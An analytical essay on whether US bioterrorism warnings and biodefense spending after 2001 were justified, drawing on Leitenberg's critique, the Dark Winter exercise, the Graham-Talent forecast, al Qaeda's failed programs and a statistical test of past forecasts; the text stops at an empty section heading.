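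Suppose that biodefense costs $6 billion a year, about what the civilian programs cost for most of the period after 2005, that it would save 500,000 lives in a catastrophic attack, and that the government will pay $5 million to save a life. The lives saved would be worth $2.5 trillion, so the spending is justified if the chance of such an attack is above 0.24 percent a year, or about one in 400. At that rate, the chance of an attack in ten years is only about 2.4 percent, so a decade without one would be the normal result and little evidence that the money was wasted.

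The same calculation can also count against the program. If an attack would kill 1,000 people and the program would save half of them, the lives saved would be worth $2.5 billion, and the program's costs would exceed its benefits even if an attack came every year. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad an attack would be and whether the defenses would work.

Some critics of the warnings accepted this reasoning. Alan Pearson, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reviewed one of Leitenberg's books for *Issues in Science and Technology* in a 2005 piece titled "Bioweapons". He thought a country might decide to prepare for a few kinds of attack even if they were unlikely, provided it had solid threat assessments and had considered the trade-offs. But he also thought it irresponsible to tell the public that a catastrophe was certain.

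### What the warners said in public

The argument for preparing for a bioterrorist attack requires only a small probability of one, but the best-known warnings claimed much more. They also tended not to separate four claims that need different evidence: that terrorists want biological weapons, that they can make them, that an attack is likely, and that it would kill a vast number of people.

Senator Bill Frist of Tennessee, a doctor who had coauthored the legislation that began the spending boom, was Senate majority leader in 2005 when he called biological weapons "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today." Leitenberg quotes him as predicting an "inevitable" attack within ten years, but no mass-casualty biological attack came in that time. Frist wanted a research effort that "even dwarfs the Manhattan Project." In a lecture at Harvard Medical School that June, he said that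 a few technicians of "middling skill" with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment could mount a serious attack. Neither al Qaeda's record nor Aum's supported this claim about capability, and Aum had failed despite having far more money.

Jeffrey Runge, the Homeland Security official who used Providence as his example, told Congress in 2008, in a single sentence, that terrorists had sought biological weapons and that "we believe that capability is within their reach." Pearson had complained three years earlier that public assessments often inferred capabilities from intentions. He also found that most of them treated an attack as certain over some unspecified period and then focused on the worst possible outcome.

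Tara O'Toole, a physician who helped design Dark Winter, was running the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center by 2005. "This is not science fiction," she said that year. "The age of Bioterror is now." She also called bioterrorism "one of the most pressing problems that we have on the planet today." *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (Bain and Cirincione, 2006) contrasts that remark with Leitenberg's reply, "No. Absolutely not," and with the 5 million people a year who were dying of malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS. Like Bonnie Bassler's, this comparison counts only current deaths, but O'Toole's ranking also depended on an estimate of how likely an attack was.

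Leitenberg identifies Vice President Dick Cheney's office as the driving force behind the Bush administration's emphasis on bioterrorism. He says Dark Winter influenced Cheney, who reportedly believed he might soon be the victim of an attack. Leitenberg is a critic, and his account relies partly on reports about Cheney's private fears. Alarm also extended beyond politicians and biodefense specialists. A panel set up by the National Academy of Sciences called the threat of biological terrorism "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era." Leitenberg found the intelligence agencies more restrained in their testimony to Congress.

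### The Graham-Talent forecast

The best-known official forecast came from the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress created in 2007. Former senators Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Missouri Republican, led the nine-member commission. The commission spent six months on its study and interviewed more than 250 officials and independent experts.

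In *World at Risk*, published in December 2008, the commissioners wrote that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency," terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. They also judged that terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. The Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast and its condition to President Barack Obama just over a year later.

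This forecast that an event was more likely than not within five years implied a chance of about 13 percent a year, more than fifty times the one in 400 that would have justified the spending in the example above.

The forecast covered weapons of mass destruction in general, not bioterrorism specifically. If the term means only nuclear and biological weapons, the forecast implies at least a 25 percent chance of a biological attack, because the total was above 50 percent and a biological attack was rated the more likely of the two. If the term also includes chemical and radiological weapons, the forecast implies no useful minimum for a biological attack, because a chemical attack could account for most of the total. The forecast also included attacks anywhere in the world, while the budget it was used to support mainly protected Americans.

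The condition made the forecast hard to test. If there was no attack by the end of 2013, the commissioners could have been wrong, governments could have acted with enough urgency, or the world could have been lucky. The condition was missing from the remark that Kelemen (2008) broadcast on NPR from the press conference, in which Graham said it was "more likely than not" that someone would use such a weapon by the end of 2013. Talent said at the press conference that the commission was trying to make policymakers and the public more aware of the danger, although its members also said they did not want to frighten people.

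One commissioner, Henry Sokolski, publicly criticized the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission nevertheless described its assessment as unanimous in 2010.

The commissioners' evidence about terrorists' abilities counts against the forecast of a better-than-even chance of an attack within five years. They accepted intelligence estimates that terrorists' biological capabilities were "rudimentary." For the forecast to be right, some group would have to improve quickly or use a much simpler kind of weapon. At an event covered in GW Today's *Former Senators Warn of Biological Weapon Attack*, Graham and Talent argued that disease agents are widely available and that biological weapons are easier to transport and harder to detect than nuclear ones. These are good reasons to think a biological attack is more likely than a nuclear one, but they don't show that either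 is likely.

### Dark Winter

Officials often drew on Dark Winter, an exercise held at Andrews Air Force Base on June 22 and 23, 2001, to describe the consequences of an attack. John Hamre, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, had the idea of testing how former senior officials would handle a biological attack. O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, then at the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, designed the exercise with two colleagues from ANSER, a nonprofit research institute. The players acted out three meetings of the National Security Council. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and James Woolsey played the director of central intelligence, a job he had once held. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself.

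*Dark Winter* (2001), an exercise script from the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, opens on December 9, 2002. Doctors have confirmed 20 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City and suspect more in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Investigators later trace the outbreak to shopping malls, where people were exposed around December 1. The players must decide who gets the 12 million available doses of vaccine, while Iraqi troops threaten Kuwait and the Pentagon wants doses for its forces.

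In the exercise, by December 15 there are 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people have died. Hospitals are overwhelmed, and two people have died in riots at a vaccination site in Philadelphia. A week later there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 deaths and no vaccine left. O'Toole, playing a health official, then shows the council a projection of 30,000 cases by early January, 300,000 by January 20 and 3 million by February 6, with a million deaths. Her notes describe the numbers as "highly speculative."

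Those numbers depend on how many people each patient infects. The projection starts with about 3,000 people infected in the attack and multiplies the number of cases by ten in each of the next three generations of patients, reaching about 3 million in the last. If each patient infected five others, the last generation would have 375,000 cases (3,000 × 5³), and if each infected three, it would have 81,000.

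Leitenberg argued that the organizers had used a rate three times the historical average. He put that average at three. Later in 2001, Martin Meltzer, Damon and their colleagues at the CDC also assumed a rate of three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. They started with 100 infected people and found that quarantine alone could stop the disease if health workers isolated at least half of the visibly ill patients every day.

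The organizers had reasons for a higher figure. Inglesby told the players that smallpox usually needed close contact to spread, but he also described a hospital patient in Germany who had infected 30 people without leaving his room. The players heard that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, so the projection's rate of ten was below that range. In its account of the exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cites European outbreaks in which a patient could infect 10 to 20 people. It adds that smallpox had never spread through a population as dense, mobile and unvaccinated as the modern one. Scientific American also warned that the virus might behave differently in today's cities than in the outbreaks that supplied the data.

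Two British researchers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, gave this defense some support in *Nature* in December 2001. According to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001), they estimated that a patient in a modern industrial country would infect four to six others, more than Leitenberg's three. The rate might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognized the disease and controlled infection in hospitals. They thought estimates of about two were too low because those estimates ignored the immunity many people had at the time. But they also wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 came from outbreaks with unusually high transmission.

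In a later review, *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (2006), Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues examined 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War and found that transmission varied greatly by setting. The first patients infected a median of two others, ranging from zero to 38. In the outbreaks they could sort by setting, the median was 12 where most of the spread took place in hospitals and one where it took place mainly in the community. The median was five when doctors failed to recognize the first case and one when they did recognize it. The largest outbreak had 134 cases.

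These medians are probably too low for a modern attack. Most people in those countries had been vaccinated as children, even if their immunity had faded, and the authorities usually faced a few imported cases rather than thousands of infections in three cities at once. But Bhatnagar and colleagues suspected that small outbreaks were less likely to get into the literature, which would make the medians too high.

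A rate of ten is therefore defensible for the early, unnoticed spread of smallpox in a hospital, but much harder to defend for three generations in a row across a country on full alert. In the script, doctors identify the disease about eight days after the attack, when most of those infected are not yet contagious. Almost all person-to-person spread therefore happens after the authorities know about the outbreak, so Gani and Leach's exception would barely apply. The organizers could answer that the script also includes a shortage of isolation rooms and many people who ignore requests to stay at home. But the last tenfold increase comes in late January and early February, just as drug companies in the script start producing 12 million doses of new vaccine a month.

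O'Toole's group later used lower transmission rates. In Atlantic Storm, a smallpox exercise it helped to run in January 2005, each patient infected by the attack infected three others, and each of those infected an average of 0.25 people. At those rates, an outbreak soon dies out unless the attackers strike again.

Dark Winter was meant to test decisions, so a bad case was a reasonable choice. In *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) concluded that leaders did not understand biological attacks or their options, that a shortage of vaccine severely limited what they could do, and that federal and state authorities might have conflicting priorities. These conclusions do not depend on whether a patient infects three people or ten. Nunn told Congress a month after the exercise that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency," which was a fair conclusion from it.

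Dark Winter was much weaker evidence about terrorists, because even its own scenario required either a government's involvement or a very unusual set of advantages. One memo in the script says that making a smallpox weapon is beyond the technical abilities of any known or suspected terrorist group, and attributes the attack to a state or a state-backed group. Another memo, which is less firm, says Osama bin Laden's group is a less likely culprit than several countries, but that any well-funded group could do it with the virus and the help of former Soviet experts.

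Dark Winter's organizers had called its figures highly speculative, but such qualifications were not widely repeated. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to the exercise several times, and Scientific American reported that the scenario "predicts" up to a million deaths. The center that now hosts the organizers' account describes both the scenario and the modeling inputs as fictional.

### The 2006 risk assessment

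Budget planners needed to know how likely an attack was, unlike the players in Dark Winter, whose scenario began after one had happened. A presidential directive, *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, called for regular assessments to guide biodefense spending, and the Department of Homeland Security finished its first "Bioterrorism Risk Assessment" in January 2006. Its analysts used a method from Battelle, a research contractor, to rank 28 biological agents by risk.

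For each agent, the analysts considered many possible attacks. They estimated the probability that an attacker would acquire the agent, produce a weapon and release it, using information from the intelligence agencies and the judgment of experts. They then modeled the harm each attack would do, with data that the Department of Health and Human Services had checked, and multiplied the two:

risk of an agent = sum over all its scenarios of (probability × consequences)

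They also gave extra weight to the attacks with the worst consequences. The computer model covered more than a million combinations of variables.

Suppose, for example, that agent A has a one in 1,000 chance of being used in a given year and would kill 100,000 people, while agent B has a one in 50 chance and would kill 1,000. Agent A's risk is 100 expected deaths a year and agent B's is 20, so A ranks higher. But if the experts have overestimated the chance of an attack with A by a factor of ten, its true risk is 10 and B should rank higher. Errors of that size are easy to make when an attack has several steps. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of three steps by a factor of three, they overestimate the combined probability by a factor of 27. Giving extra weight to the worst attacks also makes a low probability less likely to move an agent down the list.

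A National Academy of Sciences committee published a long critique of the method in September 2008. As Leitenberg recounts, the committee described the probabilities as subjective estimates the department had collected from dozens of biological weapons experts. It urged the department to model an "intelligent" or "adaptive" adversary instead.

Terrorists can change their plans in response to defenses. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against agent A, an attacker may switch to agent B. A ranking based on fixed probabilities would then exaggerate how much safety the vaccine adds, because it would not account for the higher probability of an attack with B. Fixed probabilities may work for hurricanes, since building a sea wall in one city does not send the next hurricane to another.

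Leitenberg's own, more basic objection was that he doubted the intelligence agencies had much to contribute, because few if any terrorist groups seemed to be working on biological weapons. The intelligence included groups' expressions of interest in such weapons, but jihadist statements of that kind almost never named a particular agent. He concluded that the department had really produced a vulnerability assessment. This is slightly overstated, since the analysts did estimate probabilities and expert judgment is a form of evidence. But if the experts had almost no information about real programs, the ranking's precision came mostly from models of an attack's effects.

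Senator Richard Lugar surveyed security specialists in 2005 about the chance of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Averaging the answers to such a survey can cancel out individual quirks, but it cannot correct an error that the respondents share, such as relying on the same public scenarios or the same thin intelligence. The survey is therefore better evidence of what specialists believed than of how likely an attack was.

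Leitenberg also objected to the National Academy committee's proposal to model an "intelligent" and "adaptive" attacker. He thought this would make the assessment even more abstract, because no known terrorist group had mastered elementary microbiology. The committee had the better argument about method, since planners choosing defenses need to consider how an attacker would respond to them. But its proposal could not show whether such an attacker existed, and the only one Leitenberg could find was the person who had sent the anthrax letters.

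## Why did critics say the danger was exaggerated, and what has happened since?

Milton Leitenberg thought the warnings should be judged by what governments and terrorists had actually done. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Leitenberg (2005) concluded that fewer states had offensive biological weapons programs than officials claimed, that hardly any pathogens or experts had leaked out of those programs, that no state had helped terrorists get biological weapons, and that terrorists had not got far on their own.

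### State programs and help from states

The official American count of states with offensive biological weapons programs peaked at 13 in 2001. The United States later dropped Libya, Iraq and Cuba from the list, for reasons that suggest the earlier count was too high. In November 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, announced that Libya had an offensive program in the research stage. About a year later, American and British teams working in Libya found that it had never had one. Iraq had broken up its program between 1992 and 1995, under pressure from United Nations inspectors. Leitenberg (2009) reported in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that, according to a senior intelligence official, the government's count for 2008 was six.

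Officials also became more cautious in what they said about the programs that remained. In January 2007 Michael Maples, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that China's biotechnology was advanced enough to produce biological agents and that North Korea's could support such work. Leitenberg pointed out that the same was true of the United States and nearly every country in Europe. Maples referred explicitly to efforts to develop biological weapons only when discussing Iran and Syria.

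Intelligence agencies had also missed real biological weapons programs. Western governments discovered the huge Soviet program only between 1989 and 1992, and Iraq hid its own for much of the 1980s, so a low official count does not prove that the true number is low. But there is now very little support for the steady rise in programs that officials and analysts described throughout the 1990s.

State programs matter for terrorism mainly if a state shares what it has. Leitenberg found no evidence that any state had helped a terrorist group make biological weapons. Intelligence agencies might miss a secret transfer, but there is also good reason to expect none. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna point out in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (2009) that a government that supplied such a weapon would risk massive retaliation if anyone traced it back.

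Leitenberg thought the word "bioterrorism" had obscured the gap between what states and terrorists could do. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his monograph, applying the word to any use of a biological weapon made it easy to credit terrorists with abilities that only states had. In Atlantic Storm, the smallpox exercise of January 2005, the imaginary terrorists used dry powdered smallpox, which neither the American nor the Soviet program had ever managed to make.

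### The record of attempts

In the 1990s researchers published five large databases of incidents involving biological and chemical agents, which together covered almost the whole century. Hoaxes far outnumbered real events, and most of the real events involved ordinary industrial chemicals. The Monterey Institute's database listed one death in the United States from biological or chemical terrorism between 1900 and 2000. Leitenberg complained that some analysts and even government advisory groups had counted hoaxes as biological events, although an anthrax hoax does not show that the person behind it can grow anthrax.

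He found only three groups with a significant record of trying, not counting attempts with ricin, a poison that people can extract from castor beans without growing microbes.

The Rajneesh cult contaminated food with *Salmonella* in The Dalles, Oregon, in 1984 to influence a local election. About 750 people fell ill, but nobody died and the cult did not get the result it wanted. In 2005 Leitenberg knew of no other terrorist group that had grown a disease-causing organism.

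Aum Shinrikyo's failure is more informative because the cult had almost everything a terrorist group could want: hundreds of millions of dollars, trained scientists, and a Japanese law that protected religious organizations from state interference. It worked on anthrax and botulinum toxin for about four years, but the only anthrax it acquired was a harmless strain used to make vaccine. In summer 1993, members sprayed it from the top of a building in Tokyo. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the liquid contained few spores and was so thick that the drops tended to fall straight to the ground.

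Al Qaeda made less progress, though how much less is disputed. In 1999 a Pakistani microbiologist, Rauf Ahmed, searched Europe for a dangerous strain of anthrax and for vaccines to protect the people who would work with it. In letters found near Kandahar after the American invasion, he reported that he had found neither and asked for more money. He was also unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, stopped working with him in 2000.

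His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He spent several months at a laboratory in Kandahar before the invasion forced him out. He then tried to restart the program in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached refused to cooperate, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

Officials sometimes exaggerated bin Laden's biological weapons work. In 2002 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told the Senate that bin Laden had been pursuing a biological weapons research program. A year later he told senators that bin Laden had "a sophisticated biological weapons capability." Leitenberg obtained the declassified papers from Kandahar and found that nearly all of them were journal articles and handbook extracts. The ten pages that mattered were Ahmed's letters and some notes on how to equip a laboratory and train its staff.

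### What intelligence missed

One reply to the critics is that outsiders see only the plots that come to light. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on intelligence failures (separate from the one that Graham and Talent later led), reported evidence that supports this argument. In *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan*, a chapter of its 2005 report, the commission concluded that al Qaeda's biological program had been "further along" than analysts believed before the war. The program had run for two years before September 11 and had several sites. One official told the commission that the agencies had "entirely missed" its size and might still not know about it without "a couple key pieces of paper" found in Afghanistan.

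According to some of the reports the commissioners saw, al Qaeda had isolated a dangerous organism called "Agent X." Leitenberg took this to mean anthrax and thought the claim was wrong. He asked a member of the commission whether it deserved any less skepticism than the prewar claims about Iraq's biological weapons, and the member said it did not.

The WMD Commission itself had doubts about the reports' reliability. It also judged that the agencies had been right before the war that al Qaeda had limited ability to cause mass casualties. But analysts had thought then that the group "probably" already had a small amount of Agent X. If Leitenberg is right, the group had achieved less than they believed, even though they had underestimated the organization.

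In 2010, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's work on al Qaeda and weapons of mass destruction, took a position between the two. He thought al Qaeda's scientists had apparently not yet turned their anthrax spores into a weapon when the invasion forced them to flee, the Deccan Herald reported. That implies they had spores of some kind. Leitenberg's version fits the published papers best, while the commission's depends on classified reports that outsiders can't check. In all three versions, al Qaeda had worked on anthrax for about two years without producing a weapon.

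So the agencies can miss even a fairly large program. A successful attack that killed thousands of people would be much harder to hide, and there has not been one. Because plots can stay hidden, there is reason to think more groups have tried than the record shows. But if they have, more have also failed, which strengthens Leitenberg's point about difficulty.

Leitenberg set the anthrax letters aside as an outlier because they almost certainly came from a trained American scientist. But a skilled insider such as Ivins can act alone, so the letters support a warning about laboratory staff, though most officials were giving a different warning.

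### Skill that documents do not carry

Well-funded groups failed at something that officials described as easy. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, two scholars of biological weapons programs, explain this by arguing that much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. A scientist who follows a published method may fail for months because its inventor never thought to mention some detail of handling. On this view, a downloaded recipe is only a small part of what a group needs. The group also needs experienced people who can work together long enough to learn from their mistakes.

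Several cases fit the critics' argument that such weapons are hard to make. Iraq's government failed to produce a chemical weapon between 1971 and 1978, and its biological program failed twice in the same decade, even though the government had a state's money and didn't need to hide the work from police. In 2002, Congress's auditors found that the yield and quality of anthrax spores varied from batch to batch even among established producers with highly sophisticated facilities.

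A British case shows that a written recipe may be of little use. In January 2003 London police raided a flat and found 22 castor beans, a coffee grinder and a handwritten recipe for ricin copied from the internet. An initial field test for ricin was positive. The government laboratory at Porton Down then ran 20 better tests. Seventeen were negative and three were false positives, but an employee mistakenly told the police that there were traces of ricin. Two years later, a United Nations group was still reporting that al Qaeda's associates in Britain had come close to an attack. When scientists at Porton Down tried the recipe, they got only enough ricin to kill one person, and it would have had to be injected.

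Al Qaeda's leaders seem to have understood that they needed expert help. Al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999 that looking for a specialist was the "fastest, safest, and cheapest way" to start, a view close to that of Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. But the specialists he found were unwilling or not good enough.

The main reply is that technology spreads and makes scarce skills less necessary. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, notes that some gene-editing kits sell for less than $150, that some companies selling made-to-order DNA do not screen orders properly, and that drones can now carry 20 pounds. She concludes that even people with modest training can design pathogens or produce toxins. Harmouch runs a consultancy that sells threat assessments to governments, which is a possible conflict of interest but no reason to reject her argument.

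Her evidence shows that some materials and tools have become cheaper, but not that a beginner can use them to make a weapon. A gene-editing kit would not have solved Aum's problems with its strain or its sprayer. Leitenberg traces her argument to 1986, when Douglas Feith, a Defense Department official, warned that advances in biology were making biological weapons more dangerous. Biology has progressed rapidly in the forty years since, but the attack this warning implies has not happened yet. Still, each new technology could remove a different obstacle, so the lack of such an attack so far is only moderate evidence that none will happen.

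It is also unclear how many people already have the skill. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* gives two experts' estimates of how many Americans could misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research institute, started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, excluded those without the right techniques or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. The total is perhaps up to three times as high if the private sector is included.

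Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, also started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but narrowed the pool much further. He assumed that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, one in ten laboratories has the equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough. Multiplying by these fractions leaves 40 to 70 people.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. The experts disagreed mainly about how hard it is to produce a live virus and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. Ivins's long nights in the hot suite in 2001, for example, attracted no attention until investigators went through the security records years later.

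### Did the warnings give al Qaeda the idea?

Leitenberg also made the more serious charge that the warnings had helped create the threat. He wrote that if terrorists ever succeeded with a biological weapon, much of the blame would belong to Americans who had kept telling them how useful one would be. His evidence is a message that al-Zawahiri sent on April 15, 1999, to Muhammad Atef, the head of al Qaeda's military committee. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the invasion.

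Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, wrote that al Qaeda had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easy they were to make. Leitenberg connects this with a television appearance by Defense Secretary William Cohen in November 1997. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan.

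This is useful evidence because it was a private message between two leaders, who had no obvious reason to flatter or mislead anyone, and it gives their own account of where the idea came from. They acted on the idea the next month by starting a program called "Yogurt," with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

But the message doesn't support everything Leitenberg concludes from it. Al Qaeda was interested in weapons of mass destruction well before 1999. Pita and Gunaratna write that the group had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. According to Harmouch, al Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. So American warnings at most turned an existing interest toward biological weapons.

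The dates cast doubt on the link with Cohen in particular. Leitenberg himself dates the start of al Qaeda's biological efforts to 1997 or 1998. If they began in 1997, a broadcast in mid-November that year is unlikely to have caused them. Al-Zawahiri also did not name Cohen, and his word "repeatedly" suggests many statements over a longer period.

In his memoirs, Tenet instead attributed al Qaeda's interest to Aum's sarin attack in 1995. Both accounts may be partly true, since Aum's attack also set off much of the American alarm. In that case, al Qaeda could have learned the same lesson from the news without any speeches by officials. The Rajneesh cult in 1984 and Aum in 1990 both became interested before the American publicity.

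This charge is also in some tension with the rest of Leitenberg's case. If biological weapons are as hard to make as he says, then officials who called them easy may have led al Qaeda to waste its time. Al-Zawahiri came to consider one early project, an attempt to make nerve gas from insecticide, "wasted effort and money." Leitenberg could answer that a group has to be interested before it can succeed, and that a later group might find better specialists. This is a good reason for officials to avoid advertising the weapons on television. But one message is not enough to show that al Qaeda would have ignored them otherwise. COVID-19 has since made the harm a disease can do obvious without any help from American officials, and al Qaeda's own publications have commented on the economic damage.

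### Other reasons for the absence of an attack

Harmouch thinks al Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability, and that counterterrorism stopped it. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who says al Qaeda has not attacked the American homeland since September 11 mainly because of the government's work, especially by the CIA and the National Security Agency. She adds that al Qaeda has new sanctuaries, that American intelligence now sees less of what happens in them, and that the group's leaders published new calls for weapons of mass destruction in 2022 and 2023.

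Counterterrorism clearly ended the program in Kandahar, but it's harder to believe that nothing else was holding terrorists back. The Islamic State had much more freedom. From 2014 it controlled a territory with more people than New York City, taxed its residents, and attracted 40,000 recruits from abroad. Peter Bergen, who thinks AI may now change the situation, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that the group made crude chlorine weapons and, between 2015 and 2017, some weak mustard gas. He found no effective program for weapons of mass destruction, though the group was also fighting several armies at the time.

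Biodefense may have deterred attackers. Al-Zawahiri's message offers a little support for this, because he listed the "very difficult" defense against such weapons as one of their attractions. A country with enough vaccine and antibiotics is a less tempting target. Yet al Qaeda's known program collapsed in late 2001, before most of the new money had been spent, and no group is known to have abandoned a biological attack because of an American stockpile. Deterrence is hard to observe, so this is weak evidence against it, but there is little evidence for it either.

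A simpler explanation is that biological weapons don't suit most terrorists. The practitioners Olvera interviewed point out that an attacker cannot aim a contagious disease or control when it spreads, while bombs and guns are cheaper and more predictable. In 2016 a man with no training from a terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. The anthrax letters killed about a tenth as many, even though one of the country's leading anthrax specialists had apparently made the powder.

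The reason terrorists have failed matters for the budget. If they failed because the weapons are difficult or unattractive, their failure is good evidence that the risk is low. But if governments stopped them, that failure is partly a result of spending, and cutting it could bring the danger back. Even then, most of the credit would go to intelligence and military work rather than the vaccine stockpile.

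### How the forecasts turned out

Several people gave dates by which they expected an attack, so their forecasts can be checked. Leitenberg quotes the oldest forecast in the table, by the writer John Wharton, as a caution.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wharton (1961): nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare will devastate the United States, "barring a miracle" | 1980 | Wrong |
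| National Intelligence Council (December 2004): terrorists will use some readily available biological and chemical weapons | 2020 | Right about chemical weapons, mostly wrong about biological ones |
| Bill Frist (January 2005): an "inevitable" bioterrorist attack | January 2015 | No fatal attack |
| Graham-Talent commission (December 2008): terrorists will more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere | End of 2013 | No clear case |

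The National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, made the most accurate forecast because it expected terrorists to use whatever was easy to get. Al Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of chlorine bombs from late 2006 to mid-2007. The bombs killed people, but according to a CIA officer who worked against the network, the explosions, not the chlorine, caused the deaths. The Islamic State later used chlorine and mustard gas. The biological cases have mostly been ricin plots. A man in Cologne tried to make the poison in 2018, and in 2025 the Indian police arrested a doctor in Gujarat with castor bean mash, but neither used any ricin.

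Frist's forecast was wrong if only attacks that killed someone count. Olvera mentions two attempted attacks with ricin letters, which caused no deaths. Such incidents are not what Frist meant by the greatest existential threat in the world, though a determined defender could count them.

The Graham-Talent forecast is harder to judge because it covered any weapon of mass destruction. The chlorine bombs in Iraq came before the forecast, and the Islamic State's chemical attacks came after its deadline. The sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people within the forecast period, but a government carried it out during a civil war. The commission's written forecast, which was about terrorists, therefore did not come true, although Graham's looser remark at the press conference about "someone" using such a weapon did.

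If crude chemical attacks count, the commission's forecast of better-than-even odds over five years was not foolish. It was unlucky in its timing, since terrorists carried out such attacks before and after the forecast period, in 2006, in 2007 and in several years from 2014 to 2017. But counting chemical attacks makes the forecast nearly useless as an argument for biodefense, because measures such as smallpox vaccine don't protect against chlorine. A biological attack by terrorists or a lone attacker that killed large numbers of people would justify most of the biodefense budget, but none has occurred since 2001, and Leitenberg knew of none by a terrorist group before then.

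### What 25 years can rule out

A single failed forecast at even odds proves little, because the forecaster expects to be wrong almost half the time. The 25 years from autumn 2001 to autumn 2026 are a better test of the warnings.

If a mass-casualty biological attack had always been as likely as not within the next five years, the chance of going 25 years without one would have been 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, because 25 years is five such periods in a row. Someone who claimed throughout that the risk was that high was therefore almost certainly too pessimistic.

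This calculation is a little unfair to Graham and Talent, whose forecast covered five years, not 25, and was not limited to biological attacks. If the chance of a biological attack were 25 percent every five years, the lower figure (about 5.6 percent a year), the chance of going 25 years without one would be 0.75⁵, or 24 percent. The record makes that estimate look somewhat high but does not refute it.

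If the yearly chance of an attack were about 11 percent, there would be only a 5 percent chance of going 25 years without one, from (1 − *p*)²⁵ = 0.05. Statisticians would normally reject any higher rate at the 95 percent confidence level. The record doesn't rule out lower rates, and some of those would still be very alarming. At 5 percent a year, an attack would be more likely than not within 14 years.

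The record is even less useful for ruling out small risks. In the earlier example, the spending was justified if a catastrophic attack had at least a 0.24 percent chance of happening each year. Ruling out a risk that small at the same confidence level would take about 1,250 years without an attack.

This assumes that the risk stays constant. Many of the people who gave the warnings believed it was rising as biotechnology spread. If they were right, an average over 25 years understates the risk today. A record of fifty quiet years would lower the upper limit to about 6 percent, but biology in 1976 was so different that the first half of that record would be of limited use for estimating today's risk.

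### Why the same record supports different budgets

Suppose two advisers agree on every incident since 2001 and agree that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. One puts the chance of a successful attack at 1 percent a year and the other at 0.01 percent. The first expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year (0.01 × 100,000), and the second expects 10.

If defenses would save half of those people, and the government will again pay $5 million to save a life, the first adviser should be willing to spend $2.5 billion a year and the second $25 million. The 2014 budget request included $835 million for programs devoted entirely to biodefense. The first adviser would consider that well worth spending, while the second would want to cut it by 97 percent. Neither could justify the full $6.69 billion by the risk of an attack alone, though most of that money also had other purposes.

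The past 25 years do little to settle their argument. If the first adviser is right, the chance of seeing no attack in that time was 78 percent (0.99²⁵). If the second is right, it was 99.8 percent. Someone who thought in 2001 that the two were equally likely to be right should now favor the second, but only by 56 percent to 44. Another 25 years without an attack would raise that 56 percent to 62.

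## Did companies and advisers who stood to gain shape the warnings?

Officials cannot tell from the attacks and failed plots since 2001 whether the yearly risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent, so they have had to rely on expert judgment. Some of those experts had money at stake. Complaints about them usually mix four claims: that the expert gained from a warning, that the expert did not disclose the interest, that the warning changed a government decision, and that the expert did not believe the warning.

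Gain, nondisclosure, influence and insincerity are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. Contracts and pay records can establish a gain. Nondisclosure depends on what an adviser told the officials who heard the warning. Influence is harder to prove, because it requires showing that the government would otherwise have decided differently. Proving insincerity usually takes private statements that contradict the public ones. Even if all four were proved, the warning could still be correct.

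### How a warning became a purchase

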